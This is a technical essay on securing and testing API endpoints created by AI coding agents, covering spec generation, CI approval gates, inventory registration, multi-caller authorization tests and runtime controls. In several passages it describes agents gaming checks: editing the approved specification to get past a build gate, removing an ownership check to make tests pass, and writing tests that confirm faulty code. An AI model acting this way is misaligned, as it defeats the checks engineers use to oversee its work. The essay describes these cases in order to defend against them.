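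Agents will usually create endpoints faster than people can describe them, so companies generate specifications automatically. Chen and colleagues' tool has an AI model read the code to find routes and then write the specification. The model describes each endpoint's inputs in one step and its replies in another. The tool checks the drafts for errors, has the model correct them, and merges the pieces into one OpenAPI file. When the researchers had the model do everything in a single pass, the score for replies, which combines correctness and completeness, fell from 97.0% to 72.2%.

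*LRASGen* (2025) describes another tool that uses a language model to read code, tested on 15 APIs written in Java. For each tool, the table gives the share of its statements that were correct, then the share of the real items it found.

| Part of the specification | Chen and colleagues | *LRASGen* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoints | 99.2%, 98.5% | 99.46%, 99.99% |
| Inputs | 97.2%, 97.4% | 99.86%, 98.86% |
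| Replies | 97.3%, 96.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Limits on inputs | 92.3%, 92.8% | 100%, 100% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the teams used different applications. Chen and colleagues, who covered five programming languages, also criticize earlier work for being vague about what counted as a correct answer, and they could not run the competing language-model tools themselves.

The kinds of mistake matter more than the averages. In one application, the model added a sensible rule that a "limit" input could not be negative, but the server does not enforce it. In another, Proxy-Print, the login endpoint takes the username and password in the URL, which is a known bad practice because URLs end up in logs. The model wrote that the endpoint takes them in the request body, as most login endpoints do, so anyone auditing the generated specification would have missed the security fault.

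Some tools work from recorded requests. *Carving UI Tests to Generate API Tests and API Specification* (2023) presents APICARV, which records the requests a web page makes while a test script clicks through it, then sends further requests to look for related addresses. Those further requests are risky on a live system if any of them can change data. Yang and colleagues' tool only analyses existing traffic. It drops requests for images and other page files, replaces the changing parts of each address with a placeholder, and then separates requests that share an address pattern but behave differently, for instance because some send much more data.

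Yang and colleagues measured how well tools group requests into endpoints, which is only the first part of producing a specification. Chen and colleagues also scored the contents of the specifications. On four applications, APICARV found between 2.7% and 30.4% of the inputs and got none of the replies right. Chen and colleagues were comparing APICARV with their own tool, but its weak results are partly due to its design, since it does not try to work out what a reply contains.

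A better traffic tool could still document only the fields that appeared in the traffic it recorded. Suppose one account in 200 has a fraud note, the service leaves out empty fields, and staff look up 40 accounts a day. After five working days, or 200 lookups, there is a 37% chance that no reply has contained a note, in which case the specification would omit the field. After two weeks the chance is still about 13%.

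### What an accurate specification leaves out

Even an accurate specification generated from code records only what an endpoint does, not what it should do. If the agent wrote GET /accounts/debug without a login check, the specification will show that the route needs no login. A reader may notice this, but nothing in the file marks it as a mistake, and many endpoints, such as one that returns a price list, need no login on purpose.

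Missing ownership checks are harder to spot. OpenAPI has a standard way to specify that callers must log in and what general permissions they need, but no standard way to specify that a customer may read only their own account. A customer lookup that checks who owns account 17 and one that returns it to any logged-in customer could have identical generated specifications.

A specification generated from recorded traffic can include a login requirement that the server doesn't enforce. If every recorded request came from logged-in staff, each one carried a login token, and the tool may list the token as required.

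The scores above would not show any of this. Chen and colleagues graded endpoints, inputs, successful replies and limits on inputs, but not who may call an endpoint or the replies sent to callers who are refused.

The access rule therefore has to come from a person, which is why the sample entry states it in plain words. Ideally, that person writes it before the agent starts work. An agent that writes the code first will tend to fill in a rule that describes what it built, so the rule will match the code even if both are wrong.

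### A build that fails on a new route

Generated specifications are much more useful for spotting change. Ugochukwu recommends that each build generate a specification from the code, compare it with the last approved one and fail if it finds a route that nobody has reviewed. This check would have stopped the debug route in Ugochukwu's example before it reached the gateway. Ugochukwu calls it the cheapest control and the one most teams skip, because somebody has to decide that an undocumented route is worth blocking a release over.

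The open-source program oasdiff makes it easy to compare two OpenAPI files, including their routes, fields and login requirements. But it is best known for catching changes that break other people's software, and a team could easily install that check and mistake it for a security gate. The program labels a change ERR if it will break existing callers, WARN if it might, and INFO otherwise, according to Apidog's *How to Diff OpenAPI Specs and Block Breaking Changes in CI*. The check's ready-made build step can fail on ERR or WARN, but by default it fails on neither.

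Adding a debug route doesn't break anyone's software. The table shows how several changes to the support tool would fare under a check for broken callers at its strictest setting, and under a gate that requires approval for any new route or reply field and any login change.

| What the agent changed | Check for broken callers | Approval gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added GET /accounts/debug | Passes | Fails |
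| Removed the login requirement from GET /accounts/{id} | Passes | Fails |
| Added the fraud note to the reply | Passes | Fails |
| Renamed "plan" to "tier" in the reply | Fails | Fails |
| Removed an ownership check inside the code | Passes | Passes |

The last row needs a test that sends real requests, because the specification is the same before and after the change.

An agent can also bypass a gate if it can edit the approved specification, because it can then add the debug route to both sides of the comparison and the build will pass. It could easily do this without bad intentions, just to fix a build that failed with a message about a missing route. The approved copy should be stored where the agent can read it but not write to it, and changes should require the endpoint owner's agreement.

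The generator should produce the same output every time it runs on the same code. If a language model lists a nonexistent route in one build and not the next, it will block releases at random, and developers will learn to override the check. A list of routes printed by the application's own framework is a better basis, with a language model used to check the parts the framework misses.

If agents create 40 endpoints a day, teams will soon abandon a gate that stops the build for each one. The gate can instead check for a matching inventory entry that is complete, approved and unexpired. Endpoints that meet the automatic rules or come from an approved template get their entries without delay, and the build stops for the rest.

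### Endpoints made after the build

The gate checks code before release, so it misses a table that an agent creates in a live database, or a lookup tool that an agent writes while handling a support ticket and serves over the network. Comparing the inventory with live traffic may find these later, if they last long enough.

The alternative is to make endpoints reachable only if they are registered. Ugochukwu suggests that the gateway refuse any address missing from a signed specification, and the inventory can be used the same way. To open an endpoint, an agent calls a publishing tool, which checks the required fields and writes the entry. The gateway reads the inventory and keeps the address open until the entry expires or someone deletes it.

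On a database platform, the entry and the permission can go into a single transaction, a group of commands that either all take effect or all fail:

```sql
begin;

insert into private.api_inventory (object, purpose, owner, expires)
values ('public.accounts', 'Customers read their own account',
        'ruth.adler', '2027-01-15');

grant select on public.accounts to authenticated;

commit;
```

If the inventory table requires an owner and accepts only names from the staff list, the whole transaction fails when an entry has no owner or an invented one, and the accounts table stays closed. The inventory is in a private area of the database so that the API does not publish it too.

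This works only if the agent cannot run the grant itself, so the release job should have that permission. A nightly query can report any table that outside callers can reach but that has no entry. An entry as broad as /accounts/* would also admit /accounts/debug, so the publishing tool should reject wildcards and require a type for each variable part of an address.

If the gateway has to check the inventory on every request, an inventory failure takes down every API. The gateway can work from a recent copy instead, but deleted entries then take a short time to stop working. Registration also does not stop laptop tunnels, which bypass the gateway.

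### Mistakes that pass into generated tools

Companies increasingly turn API specifications into tools for AI agents, and errors in a specification carry over into the tools. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) describe AutoMCP, a program they built that reads an OpenAPI file and writes an MCP server with one tool for each operation. It takes the login method from the file and writes code that attaches the right credential to each request. They generated servers for 77 real APIs and tried 2,190 of the resulting tools, and 1,666 (76%) worked.

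They traced the 524 failures to five kinds of mistake in the specifications. Some tools count more than once because their specification had several.

| Mistake in the specification | APIs affected | Tools affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login method missing or wrong | 8 | 416 |
| Server address incomplete or malformed | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix missing | 5 | 121 |
| Endpoint marked public when it needs a login | 2 | 24 |
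| Wrong type for an input | 1 | 4 |

One bad line in the file could disable a whole API. All 151 tools tested for the payment company Stripe failed because of how the file described the login, and all of them worked after a repair.

These mistakes were easy to notice because the tools did not work. They put no data at risk, since the servers still required a login. The dangerous error is the reverse, where the specification lists a login check that the server does not have. A tool generated from that file would work, and the study would have counted it as a success. The 76% therefore measures how often specifications are good enough to use, not how often they are safe to rely on.

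A second program used fixed rules to compare each specification with the company's published documentation, then had a language model confirm any mismatch and write a small correction. This automated repair substantially raised the share of working tools, to 94.2%, but 3 of the 19 corrections were wrong. In two cases the documentation did not give a usable server address, and the model supplied https://api.example.com. Nobody can register example.com, so this did no harm. If the model had invented a believable address that an attacker could register, the generated tools might have sent the company's credentials there.

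Generating tools automatically also means that people no longer decide which operations to offer agents. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official MCP servers with the full APIs behind them and found that the typical server offered only 19% of the available operations. Developers left out most operations that delete things and almost all of those that manage logins and permissions. The basic version of AutoMCP turns every operation in the specification into a tool. If GET /accounts/debug is in the support tool's specification, agents get a tool for it, with a name and a description.

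A later version filters out categories that developers usually omit, but it keeps any operation with at least one label outside those categories, so a read-only debug route would probably still be included. A safer inventory would explicitly record whether agents may call each endpoint, with "no" as the default.

### Security code lost when tools are regenerated

Generated tools need updating when the API changes, and the simplest way is to regenerate them all. Suppose an engineer notices that the get_account tool passes the fraud note to a customer chatbot and adds a line that removes it. A month later the account service gains a phone number field, and someone regenerates the tools from the new specification. The engineer's line was never in the specification, so it disappears. The new tool works, but the chatbot can read fraud notes again.

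In *DeltaMCP*, Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026) argue that full regeneration discards custom code of this kind, including safeguards. Their program uses oasdiff to compare the old and new specifications, identifies the tools affected by the changes, and has a language model rewrite only those. The other tools keep whatever engineers added to them.

This is a sensible design, but there is little evidence that it improves security. Pujara and colleagues measured computing costs, the number of tools each update changed, and whether the new code ran and matched the specification. DeltaMCP did better than AutoMCP on all of these across five updates to a Microsoft cloud API. The researchers did not add security checks to the tools and count how many remained after each update. AutoMCP generated the comparison tools, which contain no hand-written safeguards unless somebody adds them.

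It also might not have saved the engineer's line. The phone number changes get_account itself, so the model rewrites that tool, and it is unclear whether the model would keep a line that has no counterpart in the specification.

The engineer can avoid the problem by putting the check outside the code that gets regenerated. If the tool's database role cannot read the fraud_note column, no version of the tool can return it. If the check has to stay in the tool's code, the engineer can add a test that requests an account with a fraud note and fails if the note comes back. This test will catch the check's removal as long as it is in a file the generator does not overwrite.

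## Testing an endpoint before it can be reached

An inventory entry records who is allowed to call an endpoint, but the code behind it may enforce a different rule. A company can check by sending test requests while the gateway still blocks all other requests. The quickest tests should run first. If a one-second search of the code finds a fault, the agent can fix it before anyone spends time setting up test accounts.

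### Searching for missing rules

A static check reads code or settings without running the application. On a Supabase database, this query lists the tables in the public area that outside callers can read while row-level security is off:

```sql
select c.relname
from pg_class c
where c.relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  and c.relkind = 'r'
  and not c.relrowsecurity
  and (has_table_privilege('anon', c.oid, 'select')
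       or has_table_privilege('authenticated', c.oid, 'select'));
```

For the support tool, the query should return nothing. A similar search of the application's code can list every route that does not call the company's permission check. In Ugochukwu's example, it would have listed the debug route.

Static checks are much better at finding a missing rule than a wrong one. A policy that admits every logged-in user passes the query above, and Lovable's first security scan had the same weakness. Some research tools go further, such as BolaRay, cited in *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026). It analyses an application's database queries and checks whether the code enforces the right one of four common ownership patterns. However, it needs the source code, which a company may not have for an app that an employee built on an outside service.

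MCP servers need the same checks because they often have ordinary web vulnerabilities, such as passing a caller's text straight into a system command. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that works in stages to save computation. It searches for known bad patterns, then applies a small model trained on attacks against MCP, and sends only the uncertain cases to a large language model.

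### Generating requests from the specification

A fuzzer sends a program many unusual inputs and checks whether it crashes. It gets the addresses to call and the type of each input from the specification, so for GET /accounts/{id} it might try 0, −1, a 40-digit number and a fragment of database code.

Barach lists three established testing tools. RESTler works out which calls depend on others, such as having to create an account before reading it. RESTest chooses inputs using the constraints in the specification, and EvoMaster uses evolutionary search to find useful tests. All three mainly look for wrong results and server errors, some of which matter for security. For example, if an endpoint puts the caller's text directly into a database query, a stray quotation mark may cause an error that reveals the fault.

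However, these tools usually act as a single user. If that user requests another user's account and gets a well-formed reply, the fuzzer records a success. Fuzzers also call only the endpoints in the specification, so it helps to add any others that the application's framework prints at startup.

### Testing the login

Authentication tests check whether a caller can get in without proving who they are. *Automated Testing of Broken Authentication Vulnerabilities in Web APIs with AuthREST* (Corradini, Ceccato and Ghafari, 2025) presents a program that runs several such tests from an OpenAPI file. It finds the login endpoint by looking for "login" or "signin" in the address, then sends 100 login attempts within 10 seconds, using invented usernames and passwords. OWASP advises services to react after 3 to 10 rapid attempts.

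AuthREST reports a fault if the service never returns status 429 ("too many requests") and the service's error message stays the same throughout the test. Messages can contain timestamps or reference numbers, so the program treats two as the same if they share at least 70% of their words. One version of the test changes the username each time, like an attacker trying logins stolen from other sites, and another guesses passwords for a single username.

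Corradini and colleagues tried the test on six public APIs and found that four of them (Here, ID4I, 6 Dot and BRAINBI) had no lockout against either attack. They confirmed all four flaws by hand. The sample is small because the test needs a specification that lists the login endpoint, and many specifications don't.

AuthREST also tests tokens, the strings that logged-in callers send with each request to prove who they are. It records a normal session, then replays it with one character of the token changed, added or removed. An endpoint that accepts the altered token is not checking it properly. Only one of the six APIs was suitable for this test, and it passed.

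The token test can miss an unreviewed endpoint that lacks a login check. AuthREST replays the session a third time with no token, treats any endpoint that still answers as intentionally public, and drops it from the report. If an agent leaves the login check off GET /accounts/debug, that route will answer every replay and AuthREST will not report it. The company should therefore compare the endpoints that answer without a token against the inventory's list of public endpoints.

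A new endpoint that uses the company's shared login service does not need its own lockout test. It still needs the token test, because an agent can easily write code that reads a token without checking its signature.

### Replaying one caller's request as another

Object-level authorization failures appear only when a test uses more than one caller. Suppose the company gives customers a version of the support tool for managing their own accounts. Each of its 12 endpoints acts on a single account, for instance by showing its invoices or changing its email address, and only the account's owner may do so.

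The tester sets up four callers. The owner holds account 17. A colleague works for the same customer firm but has a separate account, number 21. A stranger from another firm has account 18. The fourth caller is anonymous. Each of them sends the same 12 requests about account 17, which makes 48 calls. The owner's 12 should succeed, and the other 36 should fail. Here is one possible result:

| Request | Owner | Colleague | Stranger | Anonymous |
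| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GET /accounts/17 | Succeeds | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| PATCH /accounts/17 | Succeeds | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| GET /accounts/17/invoices | Succeeds | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| GET /accounts/17/invoices/903 | Succeeds | Succeeds (wrong) | Refused | Refused |
| Eight other requests | Succeed | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Thirteen calls succeeded instead of 12, and the extra one reveals an object-level authorization failure. The endpoint for invoice 903 refused the anonymous caller, so it checks for a login. It refused the stranger, so it probably checks which firm the caller belongs to. But it let a colleague read the owner's invoice, so it does not check whether the caller owns the invoice. A test with only an owner and a stranger would have missed this.

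If the stranger had also succeeded, the endpoint would probably have no ownership check. If the anonymous caller had succeeded too, it would have no login check either.

The owner's calls are important because they would reveal an outage. If the service is down, all 36 calls that should fail will fail, and without the owner's 12 the report would show a perfectly secure API. The tester also has to compare each result with the expected one, not just count successes, because the total is still 12 if one endpoint wrongly refuses the owner and another wrongly admits the colleague.

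Status codes alone do not show whether a call succeeded. Under Supabase's row-level security, a stranger who requests account 17 gets a success code and an empty list, which is a correct refusal. Barach's program, also called AuthProbe, counts a leak only if the reply has a success code and contains a record with the requested number. After a request that is meant to change data, the tester should read the record as its owner to check whether it changed. Deletions can affect the results of later calls, so Ong and Vikati (2026), who tested apps written by Claude Code and Codex, ran their destructive tests on a fresh database.

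AuthProbe can run this kind of test automatically. It logs in as two or more users, lists each user's records through the API, and then tries to read those records while logged in as the other users. Barach tried it on a deliberately faulty recruitment service with two users who had three job applications each. AuthProbe found all six cases where one user could read the other's application, and reported nothing on a corrected version of the service. Barach wrote both services, so the result shows that the method works but not how often it would find faults in other services.

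The faulty service was modeled on McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. In 2025 two researchers logged into an old test account there with "123456" as both username and password. They could then retrieve other people's chats and contact details by counting down through applicant numbers. About 64 million records were accessible, though the vendor says the researchers viewed only a handful.

AuthProbe relies on the API's own lists to determine who owns what, so it fails when a list includes records the user shouldn't see. If GET /accounts returns every account to every customer, both test users appear to own everything, and the program finds no unauthorized reads. The open tables in the Lovable scan behaved this way. The program's separate test without a login would catch tables open to everyone, but not one open only to logged-in users.

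AuthProbe also tests only read requests. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 100 flaws that outside researchers reported to companies for rewards, found that the largest group involved actions on other people's records. A test that sends only GET requests would have missed those flaws, so the 12 requests for the support tool should include the PATCH, POST and DELETE operations.

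### Saying who ought to have access

All 36 expected refusals depend on the rule that only the owner may use an account. A program can check whether the endpoints follow that rule, but not whether the rule is right. The colleague might be the customer firm's bookkeeper, who needs the invoices. If the company decides that colleagues may read invoices through the two invoice endpoints, then 14 calls should succeed and 34 should fail. The colleague's successful call in the table would then be correct, and the refusal on the line above it would be the fault.

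Support staff raise the same problem. They may read any account, so a call that is normal for them would be a leak if a customer made it. Adding a staff member as a fifth caller raises the total to 60 calls, and somebody has to decide what the 12 new results should be. For example, staff might be allowed to read invoices but not change the payment card.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose writing these decisions down before any code exists, in a document they call a Verification Contract. Their sample contract, for a document service, requires that no user's request ever returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, search or export. The specification left open whether an administrator may read all documents, and the contract records that question too. An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it and answer the question.

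Sion and April argue that a person can keep up with this work because a contract grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code. That seems right for access rules. With 40 new endpoints a day and four callers for each, a company would need 160 expected results a day, which nobody will fill in by hand. But most of those endpoints will fall under a few rules, such as "owner only" or "support staff may read". The person responsible for customer records can settle the rules once, and a program can then work out the 160 results.

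The split also helps the company decide what to fix. Ong and Vikati ran 33 tests on each app, 25 for stated requirements and 8 for protections the prompt had not mentioned. If an ordinary user can open the administrators' list of users even though the prompt forbade it, the agent made a mistake. If the app accepts a one-letter password and the prompt didn't mention passwords, the company also needs to improve its instructions.

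### Tests written by the agent that wrote the endpoint

Coding agents usually write tests along with the code, and the tests usually pass. This is weak evidence that an endpoint is secure if the agent misunderstood the access rule. An agent that believes any logged-in customer may read any account would write an endpoint that allows this, and then a passing test in which the owner of account 18 requests account 17 and expects a success. If an engineer later adds the missing ownership check, the test will fail, and an agent told to make the tests pass may remove the check.

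In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write solutions to programming tasks from three standard collections, and kept only the faulty solutions whose faults were not easy to find. They then had the same models write tests. The tests found 25% of the faults when a model saw only the task description, but about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation, after producing the faulty code.

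Giving the models both the description and the code improved detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone, so they seem to have relied mostly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to question their own tests did not close the gap either. Whichever method produced them, the tests typically ran over 95% of the lines, so measuring coverage would not reveal this problem.

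The models were small ones, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the tasks were self-contained programming problems. Stronger models may do better, but the pattern also appears in research on agents' real work. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) quotes developers who say that AI-written tests "confirm your code does what it already does". *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test that expects faulty code's wrong output will pass and cover that code, so any system that rewards passing tests and coverage also rewards that test.

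A company can avoid much of this by generating the 48 expected results from the approved access rule before the agent writes the endpoint. The agent should not be able to edit them. Sion and April suggest telling the agent only which request went wrong, what happened and which rule it broke. An agent that can see all the tests may write code that satisfies only those tests.

### AI reviewers

A second AI system can check the first one's work, and it helps if the second has not seen the first one's reasoning. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services that keep records between requests, then compared tests written by the agent that had built each service with tests written by a separate verifier. The verifier started in a new session with the specification and the list of endpoints, and saw the code only later. Its tests caught more of the faults, and the difference is unlikely to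 be due to chance (p = 0.006). It also found ambiguities in the specification. In rare cases it raised a false alarm because it expected the wrong behaviour.

A verifier from another company's model family caught no more faults than one from the same family, and using two providers is more work than starting a new session. However, 46 faults are too few to rule out a modest benefit from using a second provider.

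*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice that relied on reviewers of this kind for months. The operator of the practice's software, who had no formal training in programming, had AI agents write a production system for notes, scheduling and payroll. Each change went through tests and then to a reviewing agent in a new session. The operator then tried the result on a private copy and decided whether to release it. The agents could not reach the real patient data.

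The worst problems were in the checks themselves. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported that it had stopped. Another report left checks that produced no result out of its pass rate. One monitor classified long-running jobs as failures and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted the system.

The same mistake could easily happen with the support tool. If 6 of the 48 calls crash before returning a result and the other 42 behave as expected, a careless report will list the pass rate as 42 out of 42, or 100%. It should list 42 out of 48, and the endpoints with missing results should stay closed.

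The operator dealt with untrustworthy tests by causing the failure on purpose and checking whether the test detected it. For the support tool, an engineer would remove the ownership check from one endpoint in a test copy and run the 48 calls. If they all still pass, the test is broken. This takes a few minutes and is worth repeating whenever somebody changes the test program.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside references, including OWASP's API list and US health-privacy rules, that the operator had not used to build them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%), which is impressive for an operator without training, but covering an item does not mean the software is sound on that point. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the builder, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. With no comparison project, it is also unclear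 whether the reviews reduced the number of faults.

People can check an AI reviewer by judging a sample of its cases themselves. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to help grade AI-written fixes for 46 access-control flaws, then had people grade 108 of the fixes without seeing its answers. The two sets of grades matched in 96.3% of cases. A company could do the same with a few of its AI reviewer's decisions each week.

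### Asking for secure code in the prompt

Testing takes less work if the code starts with fewer faults, and the simplest way to try to reduce them is to mention security in the prompt. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested this in a controlled experiment. Andročec wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and gave them to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain description and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. The same set of scanners then examined all 400 applications.

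The instructions in the paragraph included salted password hashing, protection against forged requests, secure cookies, and access control that limits users to their own records.

| Measure | Plain prompt (200 apps) | With security paragraph (200 apps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scanner findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the app's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |
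| Outside packages per app, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Outside packages per app, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Total findings fell by about a third, and the improvement was similar for both agents. High-severity findings in the code the agents wrote fell by nearly half. But the applications used about twice as many third-party packages, which had more published security warnings in total, though not more per package.

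Some of the extra packages had no use. Among the Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the security paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents seem to have treated "hash passwords" as a feature to add. In a comparison Andročec devised after seeing the data, the 12 applications that used only packages without a complicated build process had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one package with such a process averaged 5.1. Naming the preferred packages in the prompt would probably help.

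These results do not show whether the applications protect one user's records from other users. The scanners looked for missing security headers, risky code patterns and database injection, and most of the improvement came from settings such as headers and cookies. No scanner compared what two logged-in users could see, so the number of findings might hardly differ between an agent that followed the instruction about access control and one that ignored it. Andročec also did not confirm that attackers could exploit the findings.

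In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of repeated requests for security. They tested five assistants, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot with two Claude models, on a small website with registration, login and a private page. Each assistant received four kinds of prompt. The first only described the website, the second added the word "secure", and the third added a summary of the US government's guidelines on passwords and sessions. The last asked the assistant to check its earlier code against those guidelines, list what was missing and fix it.

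Singh and colleagues read the resulting 20 programs by hand and attacked them, for example by guessing passwords repeatedly and reusing a stolen login cookie. Adding the word "secure" made little difference. The guidelines helped a lot, and asking for a review against them helped most. Even then, Google's Antigravity and Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 still produced programs with no protection against forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command.

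Singh and colleagues gave the assistants an outside list to check against, which probably explains the apparent conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that models do not improve much by questioning their own tests. If so, telling a model to "check your access control" will help less than giving it the access rule. Singh and colleagues had only one program for each pairing of assistant and prompt, so their study can't show how much the results vary from run to run. Their test website also had no records belonging to one user that another user could have requested.

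### Scores on a backend benchmark

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how often AI-written endpoints are safe. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gives models 392 tasks that involve writing the server side of an application, checks that each program works, and then runs real attacks against it. In the first results, the best model wrote correct programs for about 60% of tasks, and on average attacks succeeded against more than half of each model's correct programs.

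Models have improved since then. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a published score of 56% for writing programs that both work and resist the attacks. The score rises to 69% when the prompt names the weaknesses being tested. So the model can avoid many of these faults but sometimes needs a reminder.

Farinha then tried giving the model general security requirements, chosen by a program that had access to the task but not the attacks. Among the programs that worked, the share that resisted every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), so only one more program was both working and secure. With 28 tasks, the difference could be chance. Some of the stricter programs failed because the benchmark's own tests broke good practice, for instance by registering a user with the password "pass1" when the program required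 eight characters. Farinha also wrote the security manual behind the requirements.

In June 2026, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from the security company Endor Labs gave a top score of 84.9% for working code but only 24% for secure code, on tasks from real software projects. By September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked first on both measures. Endor Labs leaves some tasks out of the scores because it does not consider them a fair measure of secure coding, but it still runs them as traps. If an agent passes one, the company looks more closely at how, since the agent may have been recalling a known fix.

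A benchmark score can help a company choose a model, but it cannot show whether a particular endpoint is safe. If 95% of endpoints were sound, agents that create 40 a day would still produce an average of two faulty ones daily.

### Faults that pass every test

The 48 calls check who can reach a record but not what the reply contains, so they miss a leaked fraud note unless the test also compares each reply's fields with the specification.

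Access can also change over time. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* identifies a group of flaws in which a change to a record should have ended someone's access but didn't. Suppose colleagues at a customer firm may read invoices, and one of them leaves the firm. The company running the API should test that this person's next request fails, even from a browser that is still logged in. A single round of calls on newly created accounts won't cover that case.

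In the same analysis, about 12% of confirmed cases involved an ordinary user gaining the privileges of a higher role, such as an administrator. A test finds these cases only if it includes a caller for each role and the endpoints meant for higher roles. A test of the support tool would need at least a staff login, and perhaps a supervisor's.

Some misuse consists entirely of permitted calls. A support worker who reads 40,000 accounts a day instead of a normal 40 is probably copying the database, but every call gives the expected result. Logic errors can be equally hard to spot. An endpoint might correctly let the owner request a refund but pay it twice if the owner clicks twice. Sion and April's sample contract includes a rule against duplicate payments, but a tester has to think of such a rule before testing for it.

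Test results apply only to the copy that was tested, which may have a gateway rule that production lacks. A test program that uses the company's own server credential will bypass row-level security, so it can show that the page works but not that it blocks unauthorized users.

### Testing an endpoint made during operation

Some endpoints appear while a system is running, and waiting a day for a test run would defeat their purpose. The authorization tests are fast. Barach's program scanned its test service in 16 to 114 milliseconds, depending on how many records each user had. The program and the service ran on the same machine, so a scan over a real network would be slower. At a tenth of a second per call, the 48 calls would take 4.8 seconds one after another, and a single new endpoint needs only four calls.

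The new endpoint can start at an address that only the test program can reach. When an agent calls the company's publishing tool, the tool runs the static checks and then the four calls. It has the gateway open the endpoint only if every result matches. If a call crashes or times out, the endpoint stays closed.

For a database table, the test can run before anybody else sees the change. Postgres hides the effects of a transaction from other users until it finishes, so the release job can open the table, test it and undo everything:

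```sql
begin;

grant select on public.accounts to authenticated;

set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "00000000-0000-4000-8000-000000000018"}';
select count(*) from public.accounts where id = 17;

rollback;
```

The long number is the ID of the user who owns account 18, so the query for account 17 should count zero rows. The job then repeats the test with the ID of account 17's owner, and the query should count one row. The second test is needed because the first would also count zero rows if account 17 did not exist. If both counts are right, the job runs the grant again and commits it. The test does not involve the gateway, so it suits tables better than endpoints written in application code.

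The publishing tool works out the expected results from the access rule that the person responsible for the data has already set. If the agent asks for looser access, the tool refuses and refers the request to that person.

The test accounts should contain invented data, and their logins should not reach any real customer's record. Otherwise the company has created several permanent logins that an attacker could use. Requests that change data should touch only these accounts and should not send real emails or charge real cards.

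A lockout test takes at least ten seconds, and a fuzzer or an AI reviewer may take several minutes. Once an endpoint has passed the quick tests, the company can open it for an hour while these slower ones run, and renew it only if they find nothing. If the endpoint handles personal data, it is better to finish the slower tests first, since a stranger can copy the accounts in much less than an hour.

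## Enforcing access rules on live requests

An agent may change an endpoint's code after it has been tested, or add an untested route, so a company also needs controls that refuse bad requests as they arrive. These controls matter most when the endpoint's own code is wrong.

### Five places to refuse a request

Suppose customers can log in to their own version of the support tool to view their accounts. A request for account 17 can go through five controls before it reaches the record.

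| Control | What it checks | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network boundary, such as a firewall | Which machine is connecting, and to what | Any request to a service that is open to the public |
| Gateway | The address and operation, the login, the format and the number of requests | A well-formed request from a logged-in customer for somebody else's record |
| Service-to-service identity | Which program is calling | A bad request that an approved program passes on |
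| Application code | Whatever its author thought of | Whatever its author forgot |
| Database grants and row-level security | Which tables, columns and rows the caller may use | A request that arrives under the wrong user's identity |

Besides applying default deny, a gateway can check each live request and reply against the specification. It can then block a malformed request, or a reply containing a fraud note that the specification doesn't list, whereas a discovery tool would only report it afterwards.

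Each service holds a certificate or signed token that proves its identity to other services. The account service can then accept calls only from the gateway and refuse those from a compromised laptop on the same network.

### What NIST recommends for running APIs

Chandramouli and Butcher's five identity controls are spread across these layers. Encryption protects each connection. The gateway or the receiving service can check which program is calling, whether it may call, and who the user is. The application, the database or a separate authorization system has to check whether that user may read account 17, because the answer depends on the company's records.

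Some programs run without a user, such as a nightly job that sends out invoices. Programmers often skip the user check for these programs, and Chandramouli and Butcher warn that every special case is another chance to get authorization wrong. They suggest giving the job a service account, which is a user identity with its own permissions. The same advice applies to an agent that works unattended.

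The guidelines make 18 recommendations for APIs in operation, ten basic and eight advanced. The basic ones include encrypting all traffic (even for public data), verifying the signature and expiry date of every token, checking requests and responses against the specification, setting time limits, and being able to block a single user during an incident.

They also specify that an endpoint should authenticate the caller, then authorize the request, then validate its details. Suppose a stranger tries to change the email address on account 17 and the endpoint returns "that address is already in use". The stranger now knows that a customer has that address. If the endpoint checks permission first, the stranger gets only a refusal. General filters, such as a limit on request size, can run before the login because they reveal nothing about the company's records and protect the login system from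 overload.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend limiting each user's requests over short periods, for example to 83 every five minutes. That limit would be far too high for the support tool, because a thief with a stolen staff login could copy almost 24,000 accounts in a day, while a support worker normally reads 40. A limit of ten requests every five minutes would cut this to 2,880. A daily cap would cut it further, but Chandramouli and Butcher prefer short periods because a support worker who reached a daily cap at noon would be locked out for the afternoon.

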